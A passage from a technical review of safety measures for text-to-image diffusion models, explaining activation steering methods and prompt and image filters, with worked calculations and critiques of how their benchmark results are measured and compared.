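Here q is the patch's query and d is its length. If steering also shifts every text value by δᵥ, the output of the attention operation changes by

(m′ − m) · (text average − image average) + m′ · δᵥ

where the averages are the attention-weighted values of the text and image tokens.

Suppose that a patch on the sign gives 20 percent of its attention to the text, and that the exponential factor is 4. The ratio m / (1 − m) rises from 0.25 to 1, so the share rises to 50 percent. Take one number in the output whose image average is 1, and assume the values don't shift. If the text average is 3 for the word "OPEN", the output changes by 0.3 × (3 − 1) = 0.6. If the text average is −1 for "CLOSED", the output changes by 0.3 × (−1 − 1) = −0.6, so the same vector pushes the two pictures in opposite directions. A patch of wall whose query is at right angles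 to δ keeps its old share, and its output doesn't change.

The formula is exact only if every text token has the same shift at the attention operation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, normalisation makes the shifts differ somewhat between tokens, so the prompt can influence the result in another way.

Meral and colleagues confirmed that this route matters by running the steered model but giving its image tokens the text keys and values from the unsteered model. Only 20.5 percent of the gain in text rendering and 10.5 percent of the gain in PickScore remained. The models with retrained weights also lost most of their gains in this test.

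Cross-attention behaves differently because its image patches draw only on text tokens. Shifting every key by the same vector multiplies all the scores by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to one. Shifting every value adds the same vector to every patch, though later layers can still turn that vector into different changes in different patches.

### Why averaging can miss a good vector

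The averaged vectors in the table are close relatives of the mean difference between paired prompts, except that they compare two models instead of two sets of prompts. They match the average change inside the network. The fitted vectors instead match the network's final prediction at each denoising step, by making this error as small as possible:

error = E‖v_steered − v_RL‖²

Here v_steered is the prediction of the original model with the vectors added, and v_RL is the prediction of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The reward doesn't appear in the formula.

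For PickScore, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Stretching them to the length of the fitted vectors raised the gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted ones. So if an averaged vector gives a weak result, a higher strength is worth trying first.

For text rendering, the problem with the averaged vectors was their direction. When Meral and colleagues kept only the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the averaged ones, 96 percent of the gain remained. The necessary correction can be small, as one fit that started from the averaged vectors ended only about 14 degrees away from them. Another fit started from zero and reached nearly the same gain, though its vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with those of the first. There may be many good vectors for the same task, and the average need not be one of them.

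An average gives the most weight to the largest changes in the activations, which aren't necessarily the ones that affect the picture. In the text stream, the eight directions in which the original model's activations vary most accounted for 64 percent of the squared length of the text-rendering vectors. Removing the components along those directions from all the vectors didn't reduce the gain.

Konovalova and colleagues also use averages, and they had difficulty removing glasses. A fixed vector found another way might do better, but nobody has shown that fitting one would help. Meral and colleagues had a retrained model to imitate. To remove glasses, a provider would first need a model that draws the same pictures without them, perhaps one with the concept erased from its weights. Fitting also takes more work than averaging prompt pairs. It can require up to 17 hours on a high-end graphics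 card for each image model, including preparation.

### What this means for a safeguard

The two studies are compatible because Butt and colleagues test whether a line passes through the states between two endpoints, while Meral and colleagues test whether fixed vectors at full strength can bring a model to a particular endpoint. A vector from straight to curly hair can reach curly hair even if it misses wavy hair on the way. Meral and colleagues also fitted separate vectors for many places in the network, while Butt and colleagues fitted one direction at one block and reused it, rescaled, in later blocks.

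A fixed vector may be enough for a safeguard that only has to remove a concept, because only the endpoint has to be right. The problem with fictional people matters less here, since removing a concept shouldn't require the model to learn new details. But Meral and colleagues measured average rewards and didn't test removal. An average gain of 95 percent would be excellent for text rendering, but a safeguard that fails on 5 percent of harmful requests could still let through many pictures.

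Fitting vectors to a retrained model also copies that model's faults. The PickScore model produced less colourful and less varied pictures than the original, and the fitted vectors reproduced both effects almost exactly. If a provider fits vectors to a model that has had a concept erased, the vectors will probably also reproduce any damage the erasure did to other pictures.

Curved concepts cause more trouble when a safeguard has to reduce something by degrees, such as making a battle scene less bloody without removing the battle. If steering along a straight line leaves a picture unchanged up to some strength and then changes it abruptly, a moderate setting won't reliably produce a moderate reduction. The threshold may also differ between pictures, so the average amount of blood could fall gradually even if individual pictures change abruptly.

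Removing a concept along a straight line can also miss intermediate cases when the concept follows a curve. In the hair example, removing the component along (1, 0) moves both straight and curly hair to (0, 0), but wavy hair to (0, 3). Later layers can no longer tell curly hair from straight hair, but they can still distinguish wavy hair and might draw it. A provider who computes a vector from extreme examples should therefore test it on mild ones too.

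One direction may also fit some forms of a concept better than others. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the best direction varies across a language model's activation space. Violence, for example, can mean a fistfight or a bombed street. For a concept that broad, several vectors with a gate to choose between them may work better than one. A provider needs to measure the results separately for each form.

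## How well steering works as a safeguard

Researchers usually test steering as a safeguard by generating pictures from the I2P prompts and counting how many a classifier flags as unsafe. In the strongest results, steering removes at least 75 percent of nudity detections and 50 to 70 percent of unsafe pictures in general, with little measured change to ordinary pictures. However, these counts depend so heavily on the test setup that figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

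### Safeguards at the input

The benchmark comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), which showed that Stable Diffusion sometimes produced inappropriate pictures even when the prompt mentioned nothing inappropriate. A filter that looks for forbidden words can't catch such prompts. The paper's remedy, also called Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), extends classifier-free guidance by steering the picture away from a text that lists unsafe concepts. SLD needs no training, but it has to recalculate the correction at every denoising step.

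Li, Chen and colleagues do most of this work in advance. They learn a single "safe direction" d, which the software adds to the text embedding of every prompt. Training aims at this prediction:

target = v₀ − w · (v₁ − v₀)

Here v₀ is the network's prediction without a prompt, v₁ is its prediction for a list of unsafe concepts, and w sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed, so the target lies on the opposite side of v₀ from v₁. If one entry is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the list, then with w = 2 the target's entry is 0.2 − 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.4. The software then adds d to the embedding of a prompt containing the same list and, without needing labelled pictures, adjusts d until the prediction comes close to the target.

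In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text embedding has 77 rows of 768 numbers. A d of the same size often distorted the pictures, so the team built d by multiplying a column of 77 numbers by a row of 768. This moves every token along the same direction, each by its own amount, and reduces the count of numbers to train from 59,136 to 845.

On I2P, the safe direction lowered the share of flagged pictures from 40 percent to 12 percent. SLD and a plain negative prompt listing the same concepts each lowered it to 19 percent. The learned bottleneck vectors of Li, Shen and colleagues left 29 percent of pictures flagged. On everyday captions, FID rose from 14.3 to 15.1 with the safe direction and to 18.2 with SLD.

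The safe direction worked best in combination with another method. ESD fine-tunes the model's weights to remove a concept. With ESD alone, 18 percent of pictures were flagged, and adding the safe direction lowered this to 3 percent. SDXL has two text encoders, so it needed a newly trained direction, which lowered the share of flagged pictures from 42 to 16 percent.

*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds "soft prompts" after the embeddings of the user's words, which stay unchanged. A soft prompt is a token embedding set directly by training, so it doesn't correspond to a real word. It has the same purpose as a safe direction, though this isn't strictly steering. The team trained one soft prompt each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, and the software appends all four to every request. The training data paired unsafe pictures with edited versions in which only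 the unsafe part had changed. Training adjusts each soft prompt to move the network's predictions towards the edited picture and away from the original. It also uses harmless examples to keep the soft prompts from changing other pictures.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, steering reduced the average share of unsafe pictures across the four categories from 39.2 to 5.8 percent. The stronger of two SLD settings reduced it to 22.9 percent. Steering increased the time to make a picture from 1.38 to 1.39 seconds and lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 26.5 to 26.0.

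The training seems somewhat erratic. One parameter sets how strongly the soft prompt steers the generator away from unsafe pictures. With this parameter at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the soft prompt for disturbing content left 5, 21 and 3 percent of pictures unsafe, respectively. Anyone who picks the best setting from such uneven results should test it again on new prompts.

Yuan and colleagues also tested their method on self-harm, a category their four existing soft prompts hadn't been trained on. Those four lowered the share of unsafe images from 44.5 to 14.5 percent, while a new one trained only on self-harm lowered it to 23.5 percent. Using all five together lowered it to 10.3 percent. The model therefore seems to represent different kinds of unsafe content in similar ways.

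### Steering activations

Konovalova and colleagues ran two tests of SHIFT, their steering method, on the I2P prompts. One used a single vector for nudity, and the other suppressed all seven I2P categories together.

| Test | Model | No safeguard | Best method that changes the weights | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detections | FLUX.1-schnell | 612 | 342 | 105 |
| Nudity detections | FLUX.1-dev | 605 | 173 | 152 |
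| Flagged pictures, all categories | FLUX.1-schnell | 40.63% | 33.66% | 14.04% |
| Flagged pictures, all categories | FLUX.1-dev | 38.42% | 29.19% | 15.37% |

In the nudity test on FLUX.1-schnell, SHIFT barely changed ordinary pictures on average. FID on 5,000 everyday captions rose from 31.63 to 31.91, and the CLIP score fell from 31.59 to 31.50. SHIFT also cut nudity detections on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 267 to 29.

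SHIFT's large lead in the first row is probably partly due to weak competition. Several rival methods date from older versions of Stable Diffusion and came without recommended settings for FLUX.1. Some also rely on guidance, which FLUX.1-schnell has built in at a fixed level. UCE, which edits the weights with a formula, left 364 detections on FLUX.1-schnell but only 173 on FLUX.1-dev, where SHIFT was slightly better.

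The 612 detections are of body parts, not whole pictures, and not all of them are what most people would call nudity. A group that includes buttocks but also feet, armpits and bellies accounts for 412 of them. Detections of breasts and genitals alone also fell by 83 percent, from 200 to 34.

SHIFT also works when the prompt doesn't name the concept. Only 72 of the I2P prompts explicitly refer to nudity. On FLUX.1-dev, SHIFT reduced detections by about 90 percent for those prompts and by about 73 percent for the rest.

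To suppress seven categories together, the software adds up seven vectors, each with its own gate. On FLUX.1-schnell, the share of pictures flagged fell from 36.0 to 7.7 percent for the violence prompts and from 50.7 to 20.8 percent for the sexual prompts. Six of the unsafe categories the team compared have nearly parallel vectors, with an average cosine of 0.89. Six unit vectors with that cosine add up to a vector of length 5.7, compared with 2.4 if they were at right angles. The combined vector is therefore close to a single direction for unsafe content in general.

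This may explain why steering also worked on prompts that belong to several categories. But it may also cause trouble for a provider that wants to allow one category and block another. For example, a history publisher might need battle scenes but no nudity, and a vector used to block nudity could make the battles less violent if it also points away from violence.

Gaintseva and colleagues used CASteer to cut nudity detections on an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 646 to 7. The next-best method, *SAeUron* (2025), trains a sparse autoencoder on activations after cross-attention and suppresses the features linked to a concept. It left 18 detections. With counts this small, chance could account for part of the difference between 7 and 18.

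CASteer was less effective against unsafe content in general, for which it used the average of seven vectors. The share of flagged pictures fell from 48.9 to 25.6 percent, slightly lower than the best rival's 27.0 percent. For sexual prompts, the share fell from 60.2 to 20.7 percent. For hate, it fell only from 44.2 to 29.0 percent, and SLD did better, at 22.5 percent. Hate may be harder to capture in one vector because it often depends on a symbol or on who appears in the picture, while nudity looks much the same from picture to picture.

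### SafeDIG, step by step

The methods so far need a vector or soft prompt for each kind of content, or one broad enough to cover several. SafeDIG, which Xue and colleagues designed for diffusion transformers, starts from some known categories and adapts to a new one with few examples. In the main experiment, it started from six I2P categories and adapted to sexual content.

The first step is to collect contrast activations. For each harmful prompt, the researchers write a safe version that keeps the subject, setting and style, and they discard the pair if the rewrite changes anything else of importance. They run both prompts and subtract:

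a = a(safe) − a(harmful)

The result points from harmful to safe, the opposite of SHIFT's vectors.

The second step, which the paper calls routing, chooses where to steer. The candidates are the text encoder, the double-stream blocks and the single-stream blocks. Each gets a score:

score = α · meaning + ρ · binding + η · stability − ξ · cost

"Meaning" is the average cosine similarity between the contrast activations and the embedding of the harmful category's name. "Binding" is the average cosine similarity between the contrast activations and the image tokens. "Stability" is higher when steering changes the activations by similar amounts across prompts and steps, and "cost" combines the size of the activations, the running time and the strength of the intervention. The software calculates these measures before training any autoencoder, so it doesn't have to train one for every candidate.

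The cosines between activations and text embeddings are questionable, because the two lie in different spaces. The software matches their lengths with a fixed projection, but the projection doesn't align their meanings, so the score may be a poor measure of meaning. SafeDIG's default steering site in FLUX.1-dev, the last of the model's 19 double-stream blocks, also doesn't look ideal. Konovalova and colleagues trained classifiers to tell unsafe prompts from neutral ones in FLUX.1-schnell's text stream. An unsafe prompt scored higher than a neutral one about 86 percent of the time at that block and 98 percent at the block before it.

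In the third step, a sparse autoencoder learns to encode each contrast activation a as feature values z and to decode these into a reconstruction â. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The second term penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero.

In the fourth step, Xue and colleagues transfer the autoencoder to the new category. They freeze the encoder and retrain only the decoder, on 64 or 256 examples of the new category mixed with some of the old examples. The features stay the same, but the activations they produce change to fit the new category. Retraining the whole autoencoder on so few examples might fit it to their peculiarities instead of to the category.

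During generation, SafeDIG changes the activations with one of two operations:

Blend: a′ = (1 − β) · a + β · â

Repel: a′ = a − γ · (â_harm − a)

Blend moves the activation part of the way towards its reconstruction. Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, the first of which represents harm. If the activation a is (4, 3), its reconstruction â is (1, 3) and the fraction moved β is 0.2, the result is (3.4, 3), so the harm value falls from 4 to 3.4.

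For Repel, the decoder rebuilds the activation from the harmful features alone. Suppose this gives exactly the harmful part, (4, 0). With γ = 0.2, the result is (4, 3) − 0.2 × (0, −3) = (4, 3.6). The harmful number stays at 4 while the other number grows, so Repel dilutes the harmful part from 80 to 74 percent of the vector's length without subtracting any of it.

In both operations, the autoencoder's reconstructions may also be less accurate, because it was trained on differences between activations but receives a single activation during generation.

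### Counting pictures and counting prompts

Xue and colleagues made ten pictures for each I2P prompt. On FLUX.1-dev, SafeDIG cut the share of flagged pictures by more than half, from 24.74 to 11.51 percent. The share of prompts with at least one flagged picture among the ten fell by less than a third, from 53.97 to 38.01 percent.

If every prompt had the same 11.51 percent risk for each picture, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in ten would be

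1 − (1 − 0.1151)¹⁰ ≈ 0.71

With SafeDIG, 11.51 percent of pictures were flagged. If every picture had the same independent chance of being flagged, about 71 percent of prompts would fail at least once in ten pictures. The measured figure was 38.01 percent, so the failures must cluster on certain prompts. Prompts that failed at least once produced an average of three flagged pictures in ten (11.51 / 38.01 ≈ 0.30), compared with between four and five without SafeDIG.

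A provider can use the share of flagged pictures to estimate how much unsafe content to expect overall, if users behave as the benchmark assumes. The share of prompts that produce a flagged picture is more relevant when a user gets an acceptable picture and tries the same prompt again. If each picture from a prompt has a 30 percent chance of being flagged, five attempts will produce at least one flagged picture 83 percent of the time.

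The other 62 percent of prompts aren't necessarily safe either. A prompt with a 5 percent risk per picture has a 60 percent chance of producing no failures in ten attempts (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The clustering of failures does help the provider, because a prompt that keeps producing flagged pictures is easier to find and block than failures scattered at random.

The second measure also reveals how little of SafeDIG's success may come from steering:

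| Version tested on FLUX.1-dev | Flagged pictures | Prompts with at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 24.74% | 53.97% |
| Steering in a double-stream block, without routing | 18.93% | 54.28% |
| Routing, without the sparse autoencoder | 16.86% | 46.46% |
| Complete SafeDIG | 11.51% | 38.01% |

Steering alone lowered the number of flagged pictures but not the number of prompts that produced one. Routing alone did better on both measures, which is unexpected because choosing where to steer should have no effect when no steering is applied. A rule that Xue and colleagues describe in an appendix may explain this result. It compares each prompt with a list of unsafe concepts and then allows the prompt, cleans it up or drops it. If this rule was active in the test, prompt filtering may account for more than half of the improvement in flagged pictures.

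### Safeguards that made matters worse

Xue and colleagues compared SafeDIG with four older methods that they had adapted to diffusion transformers. *SAFREE* (2024) describes a training-free way to filter unsafe concepts by changing the text embedding. ESD and EraseDiff change the model's weights, and SAeUron uses a sparse autoencoder. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of pictures that were flagged, and the second is the share of prompts for which at least one picture in ten was flagged.

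| Method | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% / 54.0% | 45.7% / 77.8% |
| SAFREE | 30.1% / 61.3% | 36.8% / 67.0% |
| SAeUron | 21.0% / 57.3% | 39.6% / 84.1% |
| EraseDiff | 23.7% / 53.8% | 45.1% / 75.3% |
| ESD | 23.1% / 58.5% | 35.9% / 64.8% |
| SafeDIG | 11.5% / 38.0% | 25.7% / 55.4% |

SAeUron lowered the share of flagged pictures on both models, but more prompts produced at least one flagged picture. ESD had the same effect on FLUX.1-dev. SAFREE raised both rates on FLUX.1-dev.

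For SAFREE, the adaptation to FLUX.1 is the more likely cause. The same adapted method lowered the rates on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is also a diffusion transformer, and *SAFREE* reports a 47 percent reduction on Stable Diffusion 3. Missing keywords can't be the whole explanation. Xue and colleagues gave SAFREE none for sexual content, because they were treating it as the new category, but flagged pictures on FLUX.1-dev also increased in all six categories for which SAFREE had keywords. A difference in text encoders might explain the increase, because SAFREE was first developed on a model with CLIP, which still supplies token rows in Stable Diffusion 3.5 but not in FLUX.1.

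SAeUron was harder to transfer to the test models because it was originally applied after cross-attention, which neither model has. It removed nearly all nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in CASteer's comparison, but the method itself may still be partly responsible for its poor results here. *SAeUron* reports lower accuracy on content that the autoencoder never saw in training, and this test deliberately included a new category. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also argues that SAeUron's training can spread one concept over several features, so suppressing only some of them would leave part of the concept in place.

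SafeDIG's own technique can backfire in the same way if applied at a poorly chosen site. When Xue and colleagues made violence the new category and steered a single-stream block, the share of pictures flagged rose from 24.7 to 28.5 percent, and the share of prompts that failed from 54.0 to 66.8 percent. This may be because badly placed steering damages the picture, and a distorted figure can look disturbing enough for Q16 to flag it. SafeDIG had a procedure for choosing its site, and a fair comparison would have given the older methods a similar search.

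Providers face the same problem whenever they replace their generator. A safeguard that worked on the old model can be worse than no safeguard on the new one, so they need to test the new model with and without it.

### How far to trust the numbers

The teams report different rates of unsafe pictures for the same models before steering, although all four used NudeNet together with Q16 to flag them. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, Li and colleagues report 40 percent of pictures flagged and Gaintseva and colleagues 48.9 percent. For FLUX.1-dev, Konovalova and colleagues report 38.4 percent and Xue and colleagues 24.7 percent.

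On FLUX.1-dev, Xue and colleagues made 256-by-256-pixel pictures at a guidance scale of 7.0, while Konovalova and colleagues made larger ones at 3.5. Both counted NudeNet detections with a confidence of at least 0.6, but they used different versions of the classifier, and the same threshold can be stricter in one version than in another. SafeDIG left 11.5 percent of pictures flagged and SHIFT left 15.4 percent, but because of these differences, the lower figure doesn't show that SafeDIG works better. Compared with each team's own starting point, SHIFT reduced the share of flagged pictures by 60 percent and SafeDIG by 53 percent.

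The classifiers also make mistakes. Yuan and colleagues checked their results with two of them. On average, the two flagged nearly the same share of the unprotected model's pictures as unsafe, 39.2 and 38.5 percent, but only because their disagreements on individual categories cancelled out. The first flagged 30 percent of the pictures from violent prompts and the second 44 percent, while for political prompts the figures were 36 and 22 percent. With PromptGuard, the figures for violent prompts fell to 5 and 12 percent.

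A classifier's false alarms can make a safeguard look worse than it is. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. If steering reduces the true rate of unsafe pictures from 20 to 2 percent, the measured rate falls only from 20 to 6.5 percent, and most of what remains is false alarms. A classifier that misses some kinds of harm can make the safeguard look better than it is. Xue and colleagues warn that low rates in unusual categories may mean that the classifiers don't recognise the harm.

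One such check supports SHIFT's result for seven categories. SHIFT counts a picture as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it, and NudeNet's classes again include feet and armpits. Q16 alone flagged about 24 percent of unsteered pictures and 6 percent of steered ones. Both rates are much lower than with the two classifiers combined, but the relative reduction is slightly larger.

Comparisons between methods are less reliable, because the inventors of a new method usually run or select the results for its rivals. SLD cut flagged pictures by about half in Li and colleagues' comparison and by less than a third in CASteer's. Concept Ablation, which fine-tunes the weights, was SHIFT's closest rival on FLUX.1-schnell, with 342 detections. In CASteer's comparison, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it had 838, more than the unprotected model's 646. Each new method also comes out ahead overall in its own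 paper. The reductions relative to an unprotected model are better evidence than the rankings, at least until a neutral team tunes and tests all the methods under the same conditions.

The measures of side effects are weak in a different way, because an average can hide serious damage to a few pictures. SHIFT's nudity vector lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions by 0.09 points. That could mean every picture matched its caption slightly less well, but the average would fall by the same amount if 1 picture in 180 dropped from 31 to 15 and the others didn't change. FID can even improve while pictures match their prompts less well. When SHIFT suppressed seven categories on FLUX.1-dev, FID improved from 35.8 to 33.8, but the CLIP score fell from 30.9 to 28.6.

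Everyday captions are also an easy test. SHIFT's gate switches steering off completely for 44 to 77 percent of them, depending on the category, because they have nothing to do with unsafe content. Steering is more likely to damage images for harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a swimming lesson, an anatomy diagram or a Renaissance painting. A provider should test these separately and look at the worst results as well as the average. In one of Konovalova and colleagues' experiments, steering against nudity without a cap on its strength sometimes removed the whole person from the picture, which would count as a success under NudeNet.

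## Filters that check prompts and finished images

A safety filter can catch some of the pictures that steering misses. It scores a prompt or a picture, and the software blocks anything on the wrong side of a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that get through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so judging a filter requires both.

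### Word lists, text classifiers and image checkers

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) report in *Latent Guard* that such a list takes very little computation and that Midjourney uses one. They tested a list on a set of prompts, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The list classified 80.5 percent of prompts correctly when the harmful ones contained a listed word, but only 54.9 percent when a synonym replaced it. Word lists also flag harmless prompts, such as one that mentions bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones", an example from *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

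A text classifier learns from labelled examples instead, so it can take the rest of the sentence into account. Qi and colleagues compared several filters on the sexual prompts in I2P and on everyday captions from MS-COCO:

| Filter | What it checks | Missed I2P prompts | False alarms on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompt | 91.0% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | Prompt | 82.0% | 0.15% |
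| NSFW Text Classifier | Prompt | 25.0% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | Text embedding, turned back into words | 25.5% | 47.7% |
| Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker | Finished picture | 40.3% | 0.6% |
| SafeGuider | Text embedding | 5.5% | 0.15% |

The two commercial services rarely flagged ordinary captions but missed most of the I2P prompts, many of which mention nothing inappropriate. The NSFW Text Classifier and GuardT2I caught about three quarters of the I2P prompts, but they also flagged a third or half of the ordinary captions, and a service that blocked that many everyday requests would be unusable.

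The miss rates are overstated because Qi and colleagues count every I2P prompt as harmful. In the studies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 described earlier, classifiers flagged only 40 to 49 percent of the pictures from I2P prompts, so some of the Safety Checker's "misses" must be acceptable pictures.

Stable Diffusion comes with a Safety Checker, which uses CLIP to turn the finished picture into a vector and compares it with stored vectors for unwanted concepts. If the picture is too similar to any of them, the user gets a black image. The checker does little about violence and other non-sexual harm. Qi and colleagues found that it removed none of this content on two test sets and 16 percent on a third, as measured by Q16. They also report that it blocked 79 percent of the prompts in the third set, which is hard to reconcile with so small a reduction.

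### Latent Guard: a list of meanings

Instead of the words, several research systems check the text embedding, which the generator needs anyway.

Latent Guard works like a word list, but it compares meanings instead of spellings. To train it, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts about harmful concepts and then rewrite each one without the concept. For "murder", the pair might be "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". Contrast pairs like these are also used to compute concept vectors.

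A small network then maps the CLIP embeddings of concepts and prompts into a new space. It uses cross-attention, with the concept supplying the queries and the prompt's tokens supplying the keys and values. When the network checks for "murder", it can therefore give most weight to "murdered" and little to "a man". Training pulls each harmful prompt towards its concept and pushes the harmless rewrite and unrelated prompts away. The software blocks a prompt if, for any concept c on the list,

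1 − cos(concept vector, prompt vector for c) < γ

With γ = 0.4, a prompt whose cosine with "murder" is 0.7 has a distance of 0.3, so the software blocks it even if it is far from every other concept.

The provider can add a concept by computing one more vector, without retraining. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond. A language model with 7 billion parameters took 0.38 seconds to classify a prompt and was less accurate on most of the tests.

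The dataset contains 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. Liu and colleagues trained on 578 of the concepts and kept 145 for testing. Accuracy was 86.8 percent when harmful prompts named a training concept and 82.8 percent when they used a synonym. With the 145 test concepts on the list, accuracy was almost the same, at 86.7 and 82.4 percent.

Liu and colleagues don't report miss and false-alarm rates separately, but when half of the prompts are harmful, the two rates add up to twice the overall error, or 2 × 13.2 = 26.4 percentage points. If the false-alarm rate were 2 percent, the filter would miss 24.4 percent of harmful prompts.

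Accuracy was lower on prompts from other sources, at 79.4 percent on the Unsafe Diffusion set and 70.1 percent on I2P mixed with harmless captions. After filtering, NudeNet and Q16 flagged only 2.9 percent of the pictures generated from Unsafe Diffusion prompts, so most of the wrong decisions on that set were probably false alarms. Accuracy also depends heavily on the list of concepts. With a tenth of them, it fell to 54.8 percent on Unsafe Diffusion, barely better than guessing on a balanced set.

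### SafeGuider: one row of the embedding

SafeGuider doesn't need a list of concepts. CLIP's software puts a marker at the end of every prompt, and the encoder lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The marker's row in the text embedding can therefore summarise the whole prompt. Qi and colleagues feed its 768 numbers to a three-layer network, which returns a safety score p between 0 and 1. A prompt passes if p is above 0.5. Training minimises

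−(average of log p over harmless prompts) − (average of log(1 − p) over harmful prompts)

A harmless prompt with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the average, while one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes raise it the most.

The dataset has 19,860 prompts, about 80 percent of them for training. It contains 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 harmful prompts that often use indirect wording, and 2,000 prompts from an automated attack that produces mostly meaningless text.

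When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it searches for words to leave out rather than refusing the prompt. It stops when the score reaches 0.8, and it keeps the cosine similarity between the old and new end-of-text vectors at 0.5 or above. If the unwanted concept were glasses, "a man with glasses in the rain" might become "a man in the rain".

Across all test sets, SafeGuider missed between 0.01 and 5.48 percent of harmful prompts. Its false-alarm rate was 0.70 percent on captions from the same source as the training data and 0.15 percent on MS-COCO.

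Altering prompts protects less than refusing them would. The network flagged 94.5 percent of the sexual I2P prompts, but the complete system removed only 83.3 percent of nudity detections. The search also added about 12 seconds per prompt on average. But a user whose harmless prompt is flagged by mistake still gets a picture.

The false-alarm rates may be too low. Both sets of harmless prompts consist of captions, such as "A lady flying a kite during the day in a park". People who use image generators often specify the lighting, the medium and an artist's name, and many of the harmful prompts are written this way. The network may therefore have learned partly to tell captions from real users' prompts. It flagged 98.6 percent of the non-sexual I2P prompts, far more than the share of I2P pictures that classifiers usually find unsafe. A test on harmless prompts from real users would show how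 much of the flagging is due to style.

### Disciplined Diffusion: harmful and harmless neighbours

A prompt can resemble a harmful example without being harmful, so *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with separate collections of harmful and harmless examples.

A small network first reshapes the prompt's CLIP embedding so that harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart. The software then finds the prompt's 11 nearest neighbours in each collection and condenses the cosine similarities into two numbers. Another small network uses these numbers to compute a safety score between 0 and 1.

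Suppose a prompt's average similarity is 0.5 to its harmful neighbours and 0.6 to its harmless ones. A filter that blocked every prompt with an average harmful similarity above 0.45 would reject it, but comparing the two averages suggests that it's probably harmless.

If the system flags a prompt, it still generates the picture but tries to blur only the harmful part. It divides the latent into patches, adds noise to one patch at a time and decodes the result. CLIP then measures how similar each altered picture is to the harmful examples. If noise in one patch lowers the similarity from 0.30 to 0.22 and noise in another lowers it only to 0.29, the first patch probably contains the harmful content. Zhang and colleagues argue that a blurred picture also reveals less than a refusal, which shows a user exactly where the filter's limit is.

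At the default threshold, the system flagged 98 percent of the sexual I2P prompts and 94 to 99 percent of those in three other sets of harmful prompts. However, 14 to 20 percent of the harmful prompts led to images that the Safety Checker classified as unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate. They report that the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 24.56 to 24.45, but a small blurred patch may hardly affect that score, so it doesn't show how many pictures the system blurred.

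The omission matters because the threshold seems to have the opposite effect from the one the paper's definition implies. The paper defines a high score as meaning a harmless prompt, and the software flags scores below the threshold, so raising the threshold should flag more prompts. In the results, however, raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 reduced the flagged share of I2P prompts from 98 to 91 percent. If the score actually measures harm, the default of 0.05 would flag even prompts with low harm scores, and false alarms could be common.

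Other figures conflict too. On one test set, the full system removed 99.5 percent of nudity detections in the main comparison but 92.8 percent in a test of its components. A version that simply blocked every flagged prompt removed only 74.5 percent, even though the filter supposedly flags 99 percent of the prompts in that set. Comparing a prompt with both collections is sensible, but these results are weak evidence of how well it works.

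### Layers in a hosted service

A hosted service can check a request several times before the user sees anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes three stages:

1. A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it.
2. A "safety reasoning model" checks all text and images going into the generator.
3. The same safety model checks the finished picture.

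OpenAI described text classifiers at the first stage of Images 2.0, released earlier in 2026. The newer system also analyses uploaded images together with the prompt, because a harmless instruction can become harmful when applied to a particular photograph. Filters may soon need to check audio and video too, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) describes a model that accepts them as well as text and images.

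OpenAI tested its system on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table gives results for one of the two Images 2.5 models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. The last column is the number of unsafe pictures shown, divided by that number plus the number of blocked requests.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Shown, as a share of blocked and shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
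| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |

The overall failure rate of 1.09 percent is low partly because 77 percent of the prompts produced safe pictures without any blocking. The last column is a better measure of how well the filters work, though it probably still overstates their performance, because some of the blocked prompts might have produced safe pictures anyway.

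The categories are also small. The percentages for wrongdoing are consistent with 7 unsafe pictures from 245 prompts, and those for sexual content with one unsafe picture from 193 prompts. The high figure for wrongdoing is therefore uncertain, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the filters recognise nudity more reliably than pictures that help someone break the law. OpenAI doesn't report how often the system blocks ordinary requests.

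### Why a filter and a generator disagree

A prompt filter and an image generator take the same prompt but are trained for different tasks. The filter is trained on labelled text to estimate whether a prompt is harmful, while the generator is trained on captioned images to produce a picture that fits the prompt. This training doesn't ensure that the filter's estimate matches whether the generated image is harmful, and mismatches are most likely on prompts unlike those in the filter's training data.

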